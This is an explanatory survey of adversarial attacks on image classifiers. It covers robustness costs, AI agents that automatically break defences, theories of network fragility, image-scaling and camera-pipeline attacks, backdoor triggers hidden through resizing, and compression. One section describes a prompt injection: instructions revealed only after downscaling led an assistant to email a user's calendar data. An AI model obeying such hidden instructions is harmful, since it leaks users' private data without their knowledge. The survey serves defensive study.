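### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report accuracy on unaltered images but rarely compare it with a good ordinary model's accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes that comparison for all 186 robust models on RobustBench. The table gives averages, with the gaps in percentage points.

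| Test | Robust models, unaltered images | Best ordinary model | Gap to the best | Gap to a similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 87.5% | 99.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 91.8% | 99.5% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 66.6% | 96.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 73.1% | 91.0% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

How much accuracy the leading robust model loses on unaltered pictures depends on the ordinary model used for comparison. It seems to lose about one percentage point against the ordinary CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, which has an accuracy of 94.78%. Against the best ordinary model, it loses almost six points and makes about thirteen times as many mistakes.

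The last column better isolates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the best ordinary models differ from the adversarially trained ones in other ways too. The ImageNet record of 91.0%, for example, belongs to CoCa, which was trained on billions of additional images. Bunzel also calculated gaps to models trained without extra data, but the ImageNet reference there is again 91.0%, so the filter evidently failed to exclude CoCa. About half of the matches in the last column are approximate, however, because nobody had published the ordinary accuracy of the exact architecture. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points, while the two CIFAR-10 gaps grow slightly.

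A designer can recover some of the loss by combining an ordinary network with a robust one. Two such combinations on RobustBench classify about 95.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, with robust accuracies of 68.1% and 69.7%.

Whether robustness is worth the loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a robust model is right on 94% of ordinary pictures and 74% of attacked ones, while an ordinary model is right on 99% of ordinary pictures and none of the attacked ones. The robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 6% of all pictures are attacked. If one successful attack does far more harm than an everyday error, the robust model is the better choice at a much lower attack rate.

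### AI agents as attackers

Many defences went without a serious test because breaking one used to take an expert days or weeks. Carlini and colleagues tested whether language models could break them instead. They searched 612,495 papers, found 211 distinct image defences with published code, and got the code from 46 papers to run. This gave them 51 defences, and they added 24 tidier teaching versions from an online course. An agent received the code and 1,000 images and had to produce adversarial examples within the usual limit on how much each image could be changed. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy on these examples was less than half its accuracy on the unaltered images.

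The agent worked in four steps, and the numbers show where the best one, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got stuck on the 51 real defences:

| Step | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model on an image | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient through it | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make a PGD attack work | 11 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the teaching versions but only 13% of the real defences. Most failures came from untidy code. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Each attempt cost between about $0.50 and $4.

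The final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from later in 2025, reports higher figures. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and all the agents together broke 37%, along with 87% of the teaching versions. A score of 100% may be impossible, because some of the defences may work. By the benchmark's rule, AutoAttack fails to break the network of Madry and colleagues, because the network's robust accuracy of 44.04% is just above half its clean accuracy of 87.14%.

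Those models are now well over a year old. In 2026, *Claudini* showed that coding agents could invent white-box attack algorithms against language models, the best of which outperformed those people had published. Gradients are easier to use against image defences than against language models, so any new image defence will probably face a competent automated attack soon after its code appears.

### Has there been progress?

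Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that even the "toy" problem of small noise remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, and that many evaluations still lack rigour. They expect research on language models to do worse, because the attacker's goal and limits are harder to define precisely. Carlini made the first point in his 2022 talk by comparing the field with cryptography. Cryptographers took less than six years to arrive at AES, which is still essentially unbroken, while researchers on adversarial examples kept publishing defences that undergraduates could break.

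The complaint is fair for defences that were never tested properly, but too harsh on the rest. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 74% in six years, and smoothing produced proofs of robustness for large photographs. Carlini himself credited the field with learning how to evaluate a defence correctly, for those who try hard. The comparison with ciphers is also uneven, because a cipher's designers can choose any function that mixes its input well enough, whereas a classifier has to agree with human judgment, which nobody has specified exactly. Rando and colleagues recommend more work on narrow, formal problems of this kind, because progress on them can at least be measured.

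### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning and to inputs designed to make a model err, which the article calls adversarial examples. The article sets no perturbation budget ε and no minimum robust accuracy.

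The Act, as passed in 2024, scheduled these duties to apply from August 2026 to listed uses such as recruitment and certain biometric systems, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, which fall under separate EU rules for approving vehicles.

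## Why the weakness exists, explanations from 2018 onward

The linear explanation of 2014 left open why training produces such sensitive networks. Later researchers looked for the cause in the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, in the training data, and in the enormous range of images that a network assigns to a single class, such as "cat".

### Errors on a high-dimensional sphere

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a list of 500 numbers that gives a point on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on. A small network trained on 50 million random points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. An attack that could move a point only along its own sphere, so that the right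 answer never changed, still found points the network misclassified. These were on average 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

The paper proves a limit for every classifier on this task. If a classifier gets a share p of the inner sphere right, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most roughly

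Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations, as in randomised smoothing. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, this is 2.33 / 22.4 ≈ 0.10. With one error in a million it is 4.75 / 22.4 ≈ 0.21, so making errors ten thousand times rarer only doubles the distance.

If a classifier is wrong on 1% of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere, most points on the sphere are close to an error. This is because almost the whole surface lies near the equator, wherever one places the poles. Errors are farthest from other points when they form a single cap around one pole, and even that cap comes within about 0.10 of the equator.

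The theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors, and it does not explain why they make them. The weakness is not inevitable even on the two spheres. One network whose design suited the task learned a perfect boundary from unlimited training data and had no adversarial examples. When trained on a million points, it did have them, although it made no mistakes on 20 million random samples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) used another method to obtain a near-perfect robust classifier for the same task from a modest amount of data.

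The geometric explanation fits real images less well. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contains 1% of the digits but lies an average L2 distance of 6.59 from a random digit. Geometry alone therefore does not require a classifier with a 1% error rate to have errors any closer than that. Yet an ordinary network that misclassified only 0.7% of digits had errors an average of 1.3 away, about a fifth of that distance.

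### Limits for every classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for images with values between 0 and 1. It concerns any class that the classifier assigns to at most half of all possible images. Let U be the highest density of that class, where 1 means that its images are spread evenly over the whole space. For a random image from the class, the probability that the classifier gets it wrong, or that noise with an L2 norm of at most ε changes its label, is at least

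1 − U·exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

If a class filled half the space evenly, U would be 2. Fewer than 0.1% of its images would then be safe from noise with a norm of 1, whatever the classifier.

Real classes are far more concentrated, which weakens the guarantee. Suppose that in every picture of a class, each of the 150,528 values stayed within half of its range. U would then be 2^150,528, and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 129. That is equivalent to changing every value by a third of its full range, which anyone would notice. The same formula holds for the L∞ norm, but at a budget of 8/255 it gives a negative probability, so it guarantees nothing for any class.

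Shafahi and colleagues also argue that a larger number of pixels does not in itself make classifiers easier to fool. If every pixel of an MNIST digit becomes a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels, the picture has four times as many values. They proved that the best possible classifier can then withstand noise with twice the L2 norm, which is the same change per pixel. These enlarged digits have 3,136 values and CIFAR-10 pictures have 3,072, yet CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 pictures. They call the question in their title, "Are adversarial examples inevitable?", ill-posed because the answer depends on the data, the norm and the noise budget.

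A theorem that limits the robustness of every possible classifier also applies to human vision, a consequence that *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) explores. People classify most adversarial examples correctly, so no such limit can hold for noise this small. *From Approximation to Emergence* similarly concludes that high-dimensional geometry alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

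### Fragile before training

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a theorem about networks instead of data. "Most" refers to random settings of the parameters, so the theorem covers untrained networks. For any fixed input with values between -1 and 1, a single gradient step of constant length changes the network's decision with a probability of at least 95%.

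The length of the step does not grow with the size of the picture, but the picture's L2 norm grows with the square root of the number of values, so the step becomes tiny relative to a large picture. A step of length 1, spread evenly over 150,528 values, would change each by less than one brightness level, although the theorem's constant depends on the network and may be larger.

The proof shows that a random network's output is usually of moderate size, that its gradient is not too short, and that the gradient hardly changes over the distance needed to change the output's sign. Following the gradient therefore moves the output steadily past zero. This is close to the linear explanation, but it is proved for nonlinear networks.

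The theorem has several conditions:

- The network sorts inputs into two classes, and its number of layers is fixed.
- The input is large, and the layers do not widen too much from one to the next.
- The activation function, which each unit applies to its result, is smooth. This excludes ReLU, a very common choice that replaces negative numbers with zero.

Daniely and Mehalel expect the result to extend to ReLU but have not proved it. A random network also has not learned a task, so an attack changes its output without turning a correct answer into a wrong one. Training can make a network either more or less sensitive. The theorem is good evidence that networks can be fragile without training, but it does not measure how fragile a trained network will be.

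### Predictive patterns that break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, put the cause largely in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

the average of y·f(x) is above zero.

It is robustly useful if it stays useful when an attacker changes every image in the worst way within the budget:

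the average of [ minimum over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] is above zero.

Suppose a faint texture scores +0.2 on photographs of dogs and −0.2 on photographs of cats, and small noise can shift the score by 0.5. The texture helps classify ordinary photographs, but an attacker can push a dog's score down to −0.3. Ilyas and colleagues call such features non-robust. In ordinary training, a classifier learns to use whatever predicts the label, so it uses the texture as readily as a pair of ears.

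Their main experiment tests whether adversarial noise contains useful features of this kind:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture, choose a class t and add small noise that makes the network answer t.
3. Label the altered picture t. To a person, the new training set is full of mistakes, such as dogs labelled "cat".
4. Train a new network on this set alone, and test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

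The table gives the accuracy on those unaltered test pictures.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, t chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, t fixed for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence. If every dog is labelled "cat", a network that learned the visible shapes would call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The network must have learned something from the noise that also occurs in real photographs of cats to reach 43.7%.

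A second experiment removed fragile features from the training pictures. To replace each original, a program took an unrelated picture and changed it until an adversarially trained network represented the two the same way internally. A network trained in the ordinary way on the new pictures had substantial robust accuracy. When an ordinary network guided the changes instead, the network trained on the resulting pictures had good accuracy but almost no robustness. The training method was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the data.

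The theory would also explain transfer, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the mislabelled set. The types that learned most from it were also fooled most often by noise made for the original network.

### What the replies changed

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to test these claims, and *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) summarises the six replies. Two respondents who were sceptical at first repeated the main experiment successfully, and nobody reported failing to repeat it.

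Gabriel Goh tested a simpler explanation, that when t is random, the noise might add a trace of ordinary, visible cat features that a network could learn from. Goh found that this accounts for a little of the accuracy in the random version, but found no sign of it when t is fixed for each class.

Nakkiran (2019) raised a more serious objection in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks, and new networks trained on them learned nothing useful about real pictures. Such noise exploits an accident of one network rather than a pattern in the data. Nakkiran also built a dataset without fragile features. Networks trained on it still became vulnerable if they overfitted or some of the training labels were wrong.

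Eric Wallace showed that a network can learn from another network's ordinary mistakes, or from its answers on an unrelated set of pictures. This suggested that the new network in the main experiment might only be copying the old one. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the experiment works between networks of different designs, which cannot copy each other's parameters, so what passes between them must be features that are useful on real pictures. They agreed with Nakkiran that some adversarial examples are bugs, and said they had never meant that the data are the only cause.

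The title of the 2019 paper is thus stronger than its actual claim. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction between attacks that use fragile features and "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of parameters.

Researchers are still unsure what the fragile features look like. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many respond to small parts of objects that people also see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the fragile features are outside classifiers trained on labels. It argues that if they were as useful as ordinary features, networks should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone.

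### How many dimensions a network's "cat" has

Salvatore and colleagues studied the whole set of images that a network accepts as a class, rather than individual features. Their "perceptual manifold" for "cat" contains every possible image that the network classifies as a cat with a probability above 90%. They sampled it with the gradient search described earlier, starting from random noise.

To measure the set's dimension they used the participation ratio. A program finds the independent directions in which the samples vary, with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and computes

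(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Three directions with equal variance give 3. Variances of 1, 0.01 and 0.01 give only 1.04, because nearly all the variation is in one direction.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the measured number of dimensions was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for photographs of one class. A second measure, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. For an ImageNet network, the number was more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. For CLIP, it was more than 135,000 for "a photo of a bedroom" and about the same for a string of random letters.

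A set that extends in nearly every direction should be close to any picture. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model, in which the set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + [ max(0, √(d/6) − R) ]²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The 6 appears because the squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 averages 1/6. In the D − d directions that the ellipsoid lacks, nothing can shorten the distance, and each adds 1/6. In the other d directions, the image is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part beyond R counts.

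With D = 3,072, d = 20 and a radius above 2, the formula gives a squared distance of 3,052/6 ≈ 509, almost the same as the 512 between two random images. In the paper's simulation, the squared distance fell to about 50 when the ellipsoid had all 3,072 dimensions. But noise that changes every value by 8/255 has a squared L2 norm of only about 3, so the toy model explains why the distance shrinks, but not why it becomes as small as it does in real attacks.

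### The test on 18 networks

The hypothesis predicts that more robust networks have sets with fewer dimensions that are farther from a random image. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy ranged from 0% to above 70%. The dimension fell from about 3,060 to about 250 in the most robust networks. The squared distance from random noise rose from near zero to about 600, and the distance from real photographs also rose. Networks trained on ImageNet showed both trends too.

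Samples from most of these sets look like noise to people. In one network with a robust accuracy of 71%, the sets for deer, dog and horse had 80 to 140 dimensions, and some of their samples were recognisable as animals.

These correlations do not establish the cause, because nobody trained a network specifically to lower the dimension of its sets. Adversarial training may cause both changes separately. It trains a network to give the same answer when an image changes slightly, which pushes the other classes' sets away. It also makes networks less confident. The robust networks were typically only 60% to 70% confident on test pictures they classified correctly, while ordinary ones were often above 95%. A 90% confidence threshold therefore selects much more extreme images for a robust network, which may explain part of the difference in dimension.

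The two predictions are also less independent than they seem. If a network's set is close to every random starting point, the search stops almost at once and the samples are still nearly pure noise. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, so in this case a high dimension and a short distance are largely the same observation.

Robustness can also improve greatly while the dimension barely changes. One adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 43%, but its set for "frog" still had 3,016 dimensions. The comparison with people is also uneven, because it counts every image a network accepts but only photographs for people, who would also recognise a drawing of a cat or a photograph with faint grain. A direct test would be to train a network to have low-dimensional sets, without adversarial examples, and then attack it.

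### Do people see anything in the noise?

Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) found in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* that people can sometimes recognize what a picture showed from the adversarial noise alone, which suggests that networks and people use some of the same patterns. For each of 200 ImageNet pictures, they made ten slightly different copies and averaged the untargeted noise from 270 networks. People who saw only the averaged noise, with its contrast increased, picked the original picture's class from a list of 20 in 80.7% of cases, compared with the 5% expected from guessing.

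The averaged noise often looked like a negative of the object, such as the outline of a shark with light and dark reversed. Adding this noise to the image lowers the contrast of the parts that identify the shark. Noise from targeted attacks more often contained features of the chosen wrong class.

The part of the noise inside the object's outline also caused most of the drop in accuracy. On its own, it cut the average accuracy of four networks from 81.8% to between 32% and 37%, while the part outside the outline cut it only to between 61% and 69%.

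This fits the idea that fragile features are fragments of visible ones, but averaging the noise from 270 networks keeps what they share and removes what is peculiar to each. Noise from a single network still looks meaningless. The network VGG-16 classified such noise correctly 5.5% of the time, about the same as guessing, compared with 56% for the averaged noise.

Noise can also shift people's judgments. Menn and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, in which people saw each picture for 60 to 70 milliseconds. Noise computed on several networks, each with an added layer that imitates the retina, lowered people's accuracy by about 10%. They may have had too little time to check their first impression.

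Later studies found that images optimised on adversarially trained networks also affect people's judgments, which suggested that robust networks process images more like people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested this directly in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026). They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two robust ImageNet classifiers labelled differently, for example one as "lion" and the other as "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judgments per picture.

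Each of the four classifiers agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made to target it. A person's choice matched that of most other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The four classifiers had to average 50%, because whenever two classifiers disagree, a person can agree with only one of them. But a classifier that matched human judgment could have scored about 86%, and none did.

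Seventeen other robust classifiers, not used to make the pictures, agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often. The pictures were not slightly altered photographs, so adversarial training had not directly taught the classifiers how to label them. A network can therefore keep the same answer when small noise is added and still place the boundary between two classes differently from people.

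### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| High-dimensional geometry | Robustness improves only if ordinary errors become rarer | True on the spheres, but adversarial training on CIFAR-10 improves robustness while ordinary errors increase |
| Near-linear networks | One gradient step changes the answer, even before training | Proved for some random networks, and common in trained ones |
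| Fragile features | Noise transfers, and a new network can learn about real pictures from it | True of standard attacks, but not of Nakkiran's examples |
| Bugs in one network | Noise does not transfer, and better training removes it | True of Nakkiran's examples, but not of most noise that attackers use |
| High-dimensional class sets | Lowering the dimension makes a network more robust | Correlation across 18 networks, with no direct test |

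Most of these explanations are compatible. A network can start out fragile because it is nearly linear, then learn fragile features because they predict the labels, and also have some accidental blind spots. The explanations conflict only when one is taken to cover every adversarial example, as in the claims that all of them exploit predictive features or that geometry makes all of them unavoidable.

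Salvatore and colleagues see a conflict between their account and the one based on fragile features. If fragile features were the only cause, they argue, a robust network would stop responding to certain features, but the whole set of images it accepts as members of a class would not shrink. The two accounts may conflict less than this suggests, because a network that stops responding to thousands of faint patterns will no longer classify noise made of those patterns as a cat, so the set of images it accepts as cats should shrink too.

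## Noise aimed at the steps before the model, 2017 onward

In a working system, other software develops, resizes and often compresses a picture before the classifier receives it, and attackers can target those steps rather than the classifier itself. Some of these attacks would succeed even if the classifier had no weaknesses.

### A picture that changes when it shrinks

Many classifiers accept pictures of only one size, so other software shrinks most photographs first. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, made pictures that look like a sheep at full size and like a wolf once shrunk. The classifier then labels the picture "wolf", which is correct for the shrunken version it receives.

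The attack works because many resizing methods discard most of a picture's pixels. The simplest, nearest-neighbour scaling, keeps one pixel from each small block. When it shrinks a picture from 1024 × 1024 to 256 × 256, it keeps 65,536 of 1,048,576 pixels, or one in sixteen. An attacker who changes only those pixels controls the whole result and leaves the rest of the original picture unchanged.

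Changes to individual pixels can be large without being obvious. Suppose every pixel in a 4 × 4 block has a brightness of 200, and the hidden picture requires a brightness of 80 at that point. The attacker lowers one pixel by 120, far more than the usual limit of 8. But someone looking at the whole picture blends neighbouring pixels together, and the block's average brightness falls by only 120/16 = 7.5. A black picture is hardest to hide in a white one, because people may notice the dark dots.

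With x for the original and T for the hidden picture, the attacker looks for the δ that will

minimise the L2 norm of δ, subject to shrink(x + δ) matching T to within a small tolerance,

with every value in its valid range. Shrinking only computes weighted sums of pixel values, so this problem has no misleading local minima, unlike the search for noise that fools a neural network. A standard solver can work through it one row or column at a time.

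Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, worked out which resizing methods are vulnerable. Each method computes a new pixel from a small window of old ones, and the share of the picture it reads is at most

(window width / shrinking ratio)².

The table shows how this applies to the methods in OpenCV and TensorFlow, two widely used software libraries. A ratio of 4 means the picture's width and height are each divided by four.

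| Method | Window width | Share read at ratio 4 | Share read at ratio 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Bicubic | 4 | all | 1/4 |
| Area | same as the ratio | all | all |

An attacker can therefore make the attack easier by starting with a larger picture. Sizes that make the scaling ratio an odd whole number help even more, because the smoother methods in these two libraries then behave like nearest-neighbour scaling.

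Quiring and colleagues showed altered images to 36 people. At scaling ratios above 5, most participants noticed only the original picture in images made for OpenCV and TensorFlow. A third library, Pillow, uses a window that widens with the ratio in every method except nearest-neighbour. Participants always spotted the hidden picture in images made for Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods.

### What the attacker has to know

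The attacker needs to know the resizing method and the final size, but nothing about the model's structure, parameters or training data. Few combinations are plausible. Xiao and colleagues considered 100 sizes and six methods, and tested four combinations with each picture, so 150 queries covered all 600. Estimating a full gradient one value at a time takes far more queries. Once the attacker has found the settings, they can reuse them for every picture.

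Researchers tried the attack on four commercial image-recognition services by hiding the same picture of a sheep in each of 935 photographs of other things. The services of Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labelled every altered photograph as a sheep or goat. Microsoft's Azure tagged more than 60% of them as "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9. The test does not show how well the attack would work with other hidden pictures.

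Adversarial training gives no protection, because the classifier receives an ordinary picture of a sheep with no noise in it. But if the software crops, blurs or rotates the picture before shrinking it, the attacker has to know those steps too, which makes the attack fragile. Konrad Rieck, who worked on the 2020 analysis, said in a press release from TU Braunschweig (2020) that nobody had yet reported a real attack.

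*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) combines scaling with ordinary adversarial noise by targeting the resizing step and the model together. The combined attack loses the main advantage of the original scaling attack, which did not depend on the model.

### Using every pixel

Area scaling computes each new pixel as the plain average of the block it replaces. In the example above, the attacker has to lower the block's average by 120, which takes a total change of 16 × 120 = 1,920. Even if the attacker turns pixels black, at least ten of the sixteen have to change, so the hidden picture starts to show at full size.

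Quiring and colleagues designed two attacks against area scaling. One spread the change over each block, and the other changed as few pixels as possible. Both always produced the hidden picture's class, but they overwrote so much of the original that parts of the hidden picture were visible in every case. Choosing an original that resembled the hidden picture did not solve the problem.

Area scaling is still somewhat vulnerable. If an attacker prepares a picture for nearest-neighbour scaling and the system uses area scaling instead, faint traces of the changed pixels remain in the average. These traces were too weak to produce the attacker's chosen class, but the classifier sometimes made a different mistake.

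Quiring and colleagues remove these traces by repairing the picture before shrinking it. Their filter finds the pixels that the resizing method will use and replaces each with the median of nearby pixels that the method will not use. An attacker would have to change about half of those neighbours to control the median. The filter restored the original classification for at least 99.6% of the attack pictures and left the classification unchanged for at least 98.9% of unaltered pictures. Filtering a picture took roughly a tenth of the time that the VGG19 network needed to classify it.

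This defence has a much firmer basis than most defences against adversarial noise, because a resizing method is a short, known formula. A designer can calculate exactly which pixels affect the resized image, which nobody can do for a deep network's output.

### Detecting the hidden picture

Preventing an attack does not reveal that someone tried one, which matters to anyone checking training pictures. In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, Quiring and Rieck (2020) used scaling to hide a backdoor trigger, a small black square that appeared in the training pictures only after shrinking. Hiding the square did not make the backdoor less effective, and with 5% of the training pictures altered, the backdoor worked almost every time.

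Xiao and colleagues had proposed checking a suspicious picture by shrinking it, enlarging it again and comparing its brightness values with those of the original. Quiring and Rieck found that this check missed the backdoors, because a small square hardly changes these values, while a hidden wolf changes them a lot. They also got larger changes past the check by matching the hidden picture's brightness values to those of the visible one.

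*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) compares 19 detection methods on equal numbers of altered and unaltered pictures, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best new methods look for a regular pattern. If the attacker changes every fourth pixel in a picture 1,024 pixels wide, the changes repeat 256 times across it. Splitting the picture into waves of different frequencies then shows peaks at 256 and its multiples.

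| Detection method | Whole picture replaced | Small trigger added |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of peaks from their expected positions | 100% | 81.0% |
| Strength of the expected peaks | 99.9% | 89.8% |
| Comparison with a repaired copy | 99.8% | 50.2% |
| The 2019 check of brightness values | 98.9% | 50.4% |
| Counting peaks anywhere | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The last method comes from *Decamouflage* (2020), which treated more than one peak as a sign of an attack. Ordinary photographs can have several peaks too, for example when they show a car's radiator grille.

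An attacker who knows about the frequency methods can defeat them. Adding a few extra peaks cut the accuracy of the first method to 62%, while the shrunken pictures still produced the intended class 99% of the time. Comparing the picture with a repaired copy is harder to evade, because the attacker would have to alter the neighbouring pixels too, but it works well only when the hidden picture replaces the whole scene. For small triggers, the comparison has to be made patch by patch, and an attacker might evade it by spreading the trigger over several patches.

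### Text that only an AI assistant receives

Chat assistants also shrink large pictures, and they can read any text that appears as a result. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes pictures that look harmless at full size but contain written instructions after shrinking. The security company demonstrated the attack on several Google products and on Genspark, another AI assistant. In one case, an assistant sent data from a user's calendar to an outside email address. Its settings allowed it to use tools such as the calendar without asking first.

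The model read the text correctly, so this was not a classification error. The failure was that it followed instructions from a picture and the user had no chance to see them. One interface displayed the full-size picture while the model received the smaller one. Trail of Bits gives no success rates, but its demonstrations show that vulnerable resizing was still in use five years after researchers had explained how to prevent the attack.

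The company recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, showing users exactly what the model receives, and requiring confirmation before sensitive actions. It advises against relying on a safer resizing method. This seems to contradict the 2020 results on area scaling, but the two attacks have different goals. Replacing a sheep with a wolf means changing the whole picture, while text needs only enough contrast to be legible, so faint traces that are harmless to a classifier might still be readable. Confirmation also protects against instructions that arrive in other ways. The Black Hat Europe talk *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025) lists audio conversion among the other preparation steps that could expose hidden instructions.

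### Inside the camera

A camera sensor records one number per pixel, and the camera's image processor turns this raw data into a colour picture. It corrects the white balance, works out the missing colours from neighbouring pixels, removes noise, adjusts colour and contrast, and usually compresses the result. *All You Need is RAW* (2021) notes that manufacturers keep these steps secret and that the steps have no usable gradient.

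An attacker can run raw files through a camera's image processor, train a surrogate network to produce the same pictures, and use that network's gradients to design noise. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) used this method to produce noise that fooled a classifier behind one camera's processor or lens but not the same classifier behind other cameras. Targeted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on recent automotive processors and lenses. Results from testing a classifier with one camera therefore may not hold for another.

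In *Adversarial RAW*, Li and Chen (2022) combined this method with image scaling. They altered raw files so that the processed picture looked normal at full size but became a different picture when software shrank it. They tested this on OpenISP, a camera-processing pipeline, without using its gradients. The classifier assigned the shrunken pictures to the chosen class every time, for five hidden pictures and two resizing methods. This success rate counts only the classifier's output, but with bicubic scaling, the change for at least one of the five hidden pictures exceeded the limit Li and Chen had set for a convincing disguise.

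Simple averaging or median filters on the raw data cut the success rate to zero, although the attack had not been designed to survive them. The attacker also has to alter the raw file, not the scene in front of the lens. Someone with that much access to a car's camera could substitute another picture. The attack makes more sense when people submit raw files and someone else inspects the results.

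### Compression before or after the noise

Lossy compression, such as JPEG, makes files smaller by discarding fine detail. In 2017, researchers proposed compressing pictures as a defence because it also discards much of the fine noise that ordinary attacks have already added. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) reversed the order in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*. They compressed the picture first and then added noise computed for the compressed version.

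Their explanation starts with the margin, the correct class's lead over its closest rival. As in DeepFool, dividing the margin by the norm of its gradient gives the rough distance to the decision boundary. In the DeepFool example, "cat" led "dog" by 4 to 3 and the boundary was 0.5 away. If compression removes some of the fur and the scores become 3.7 and 3.2, while the gradient stays the same, the distance falls to 0.25 and half as much noise is enough to change the answer.

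Evans and colleagues tested this idea on small variations of 100 correctly classified pictures. With stronger compression, the average margin shrank and the network misclassified more of the variations. The test is only indirect evidence, because the program changed each picture before compressing it, while the attack changes the picture after compression. The paper also presents a formula as an upper limit on the safe distance, but its argument supports a lower limit, because if the scores can change only so fast, noise must reach a certain size before it can change the answer.

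The order of compression and adversarial noise affected accuracy in a test on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. A ResNet-18 network correctly classified 79.3% of the unaltered pictures, 45.9% when one-step noise was added before compression, and 8.5% when it was added after.

It is less certain how much compression strengthens an attack. For the same network under one-step noise without compression, the paper gives an accuracy of 23.4% in one place and 10.0% in another, so compressing first lowered accuracy by either 15 points or less than 2. The larger differences on ImageNet may come from the noise budget, which the listed default settings make at least twice as large for the attacks with JPEG. Compression can also weaken an attack. On CIFAR-100, PGD cut the ResNet-18's accuracy to 0.01% without compression but only to 4.7% with JPEG first.

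The comparison on six adversarially trained CIFAR-100 models is more informative, because all the attacks had a budget of 8/255. Compressing the images first lowered accuracy under PGD by a further 4.5 to 8.2 points. Some of that loss may come from the compression itself, since stronger JPEG compression with no attack lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 80.1% to 66.3%.

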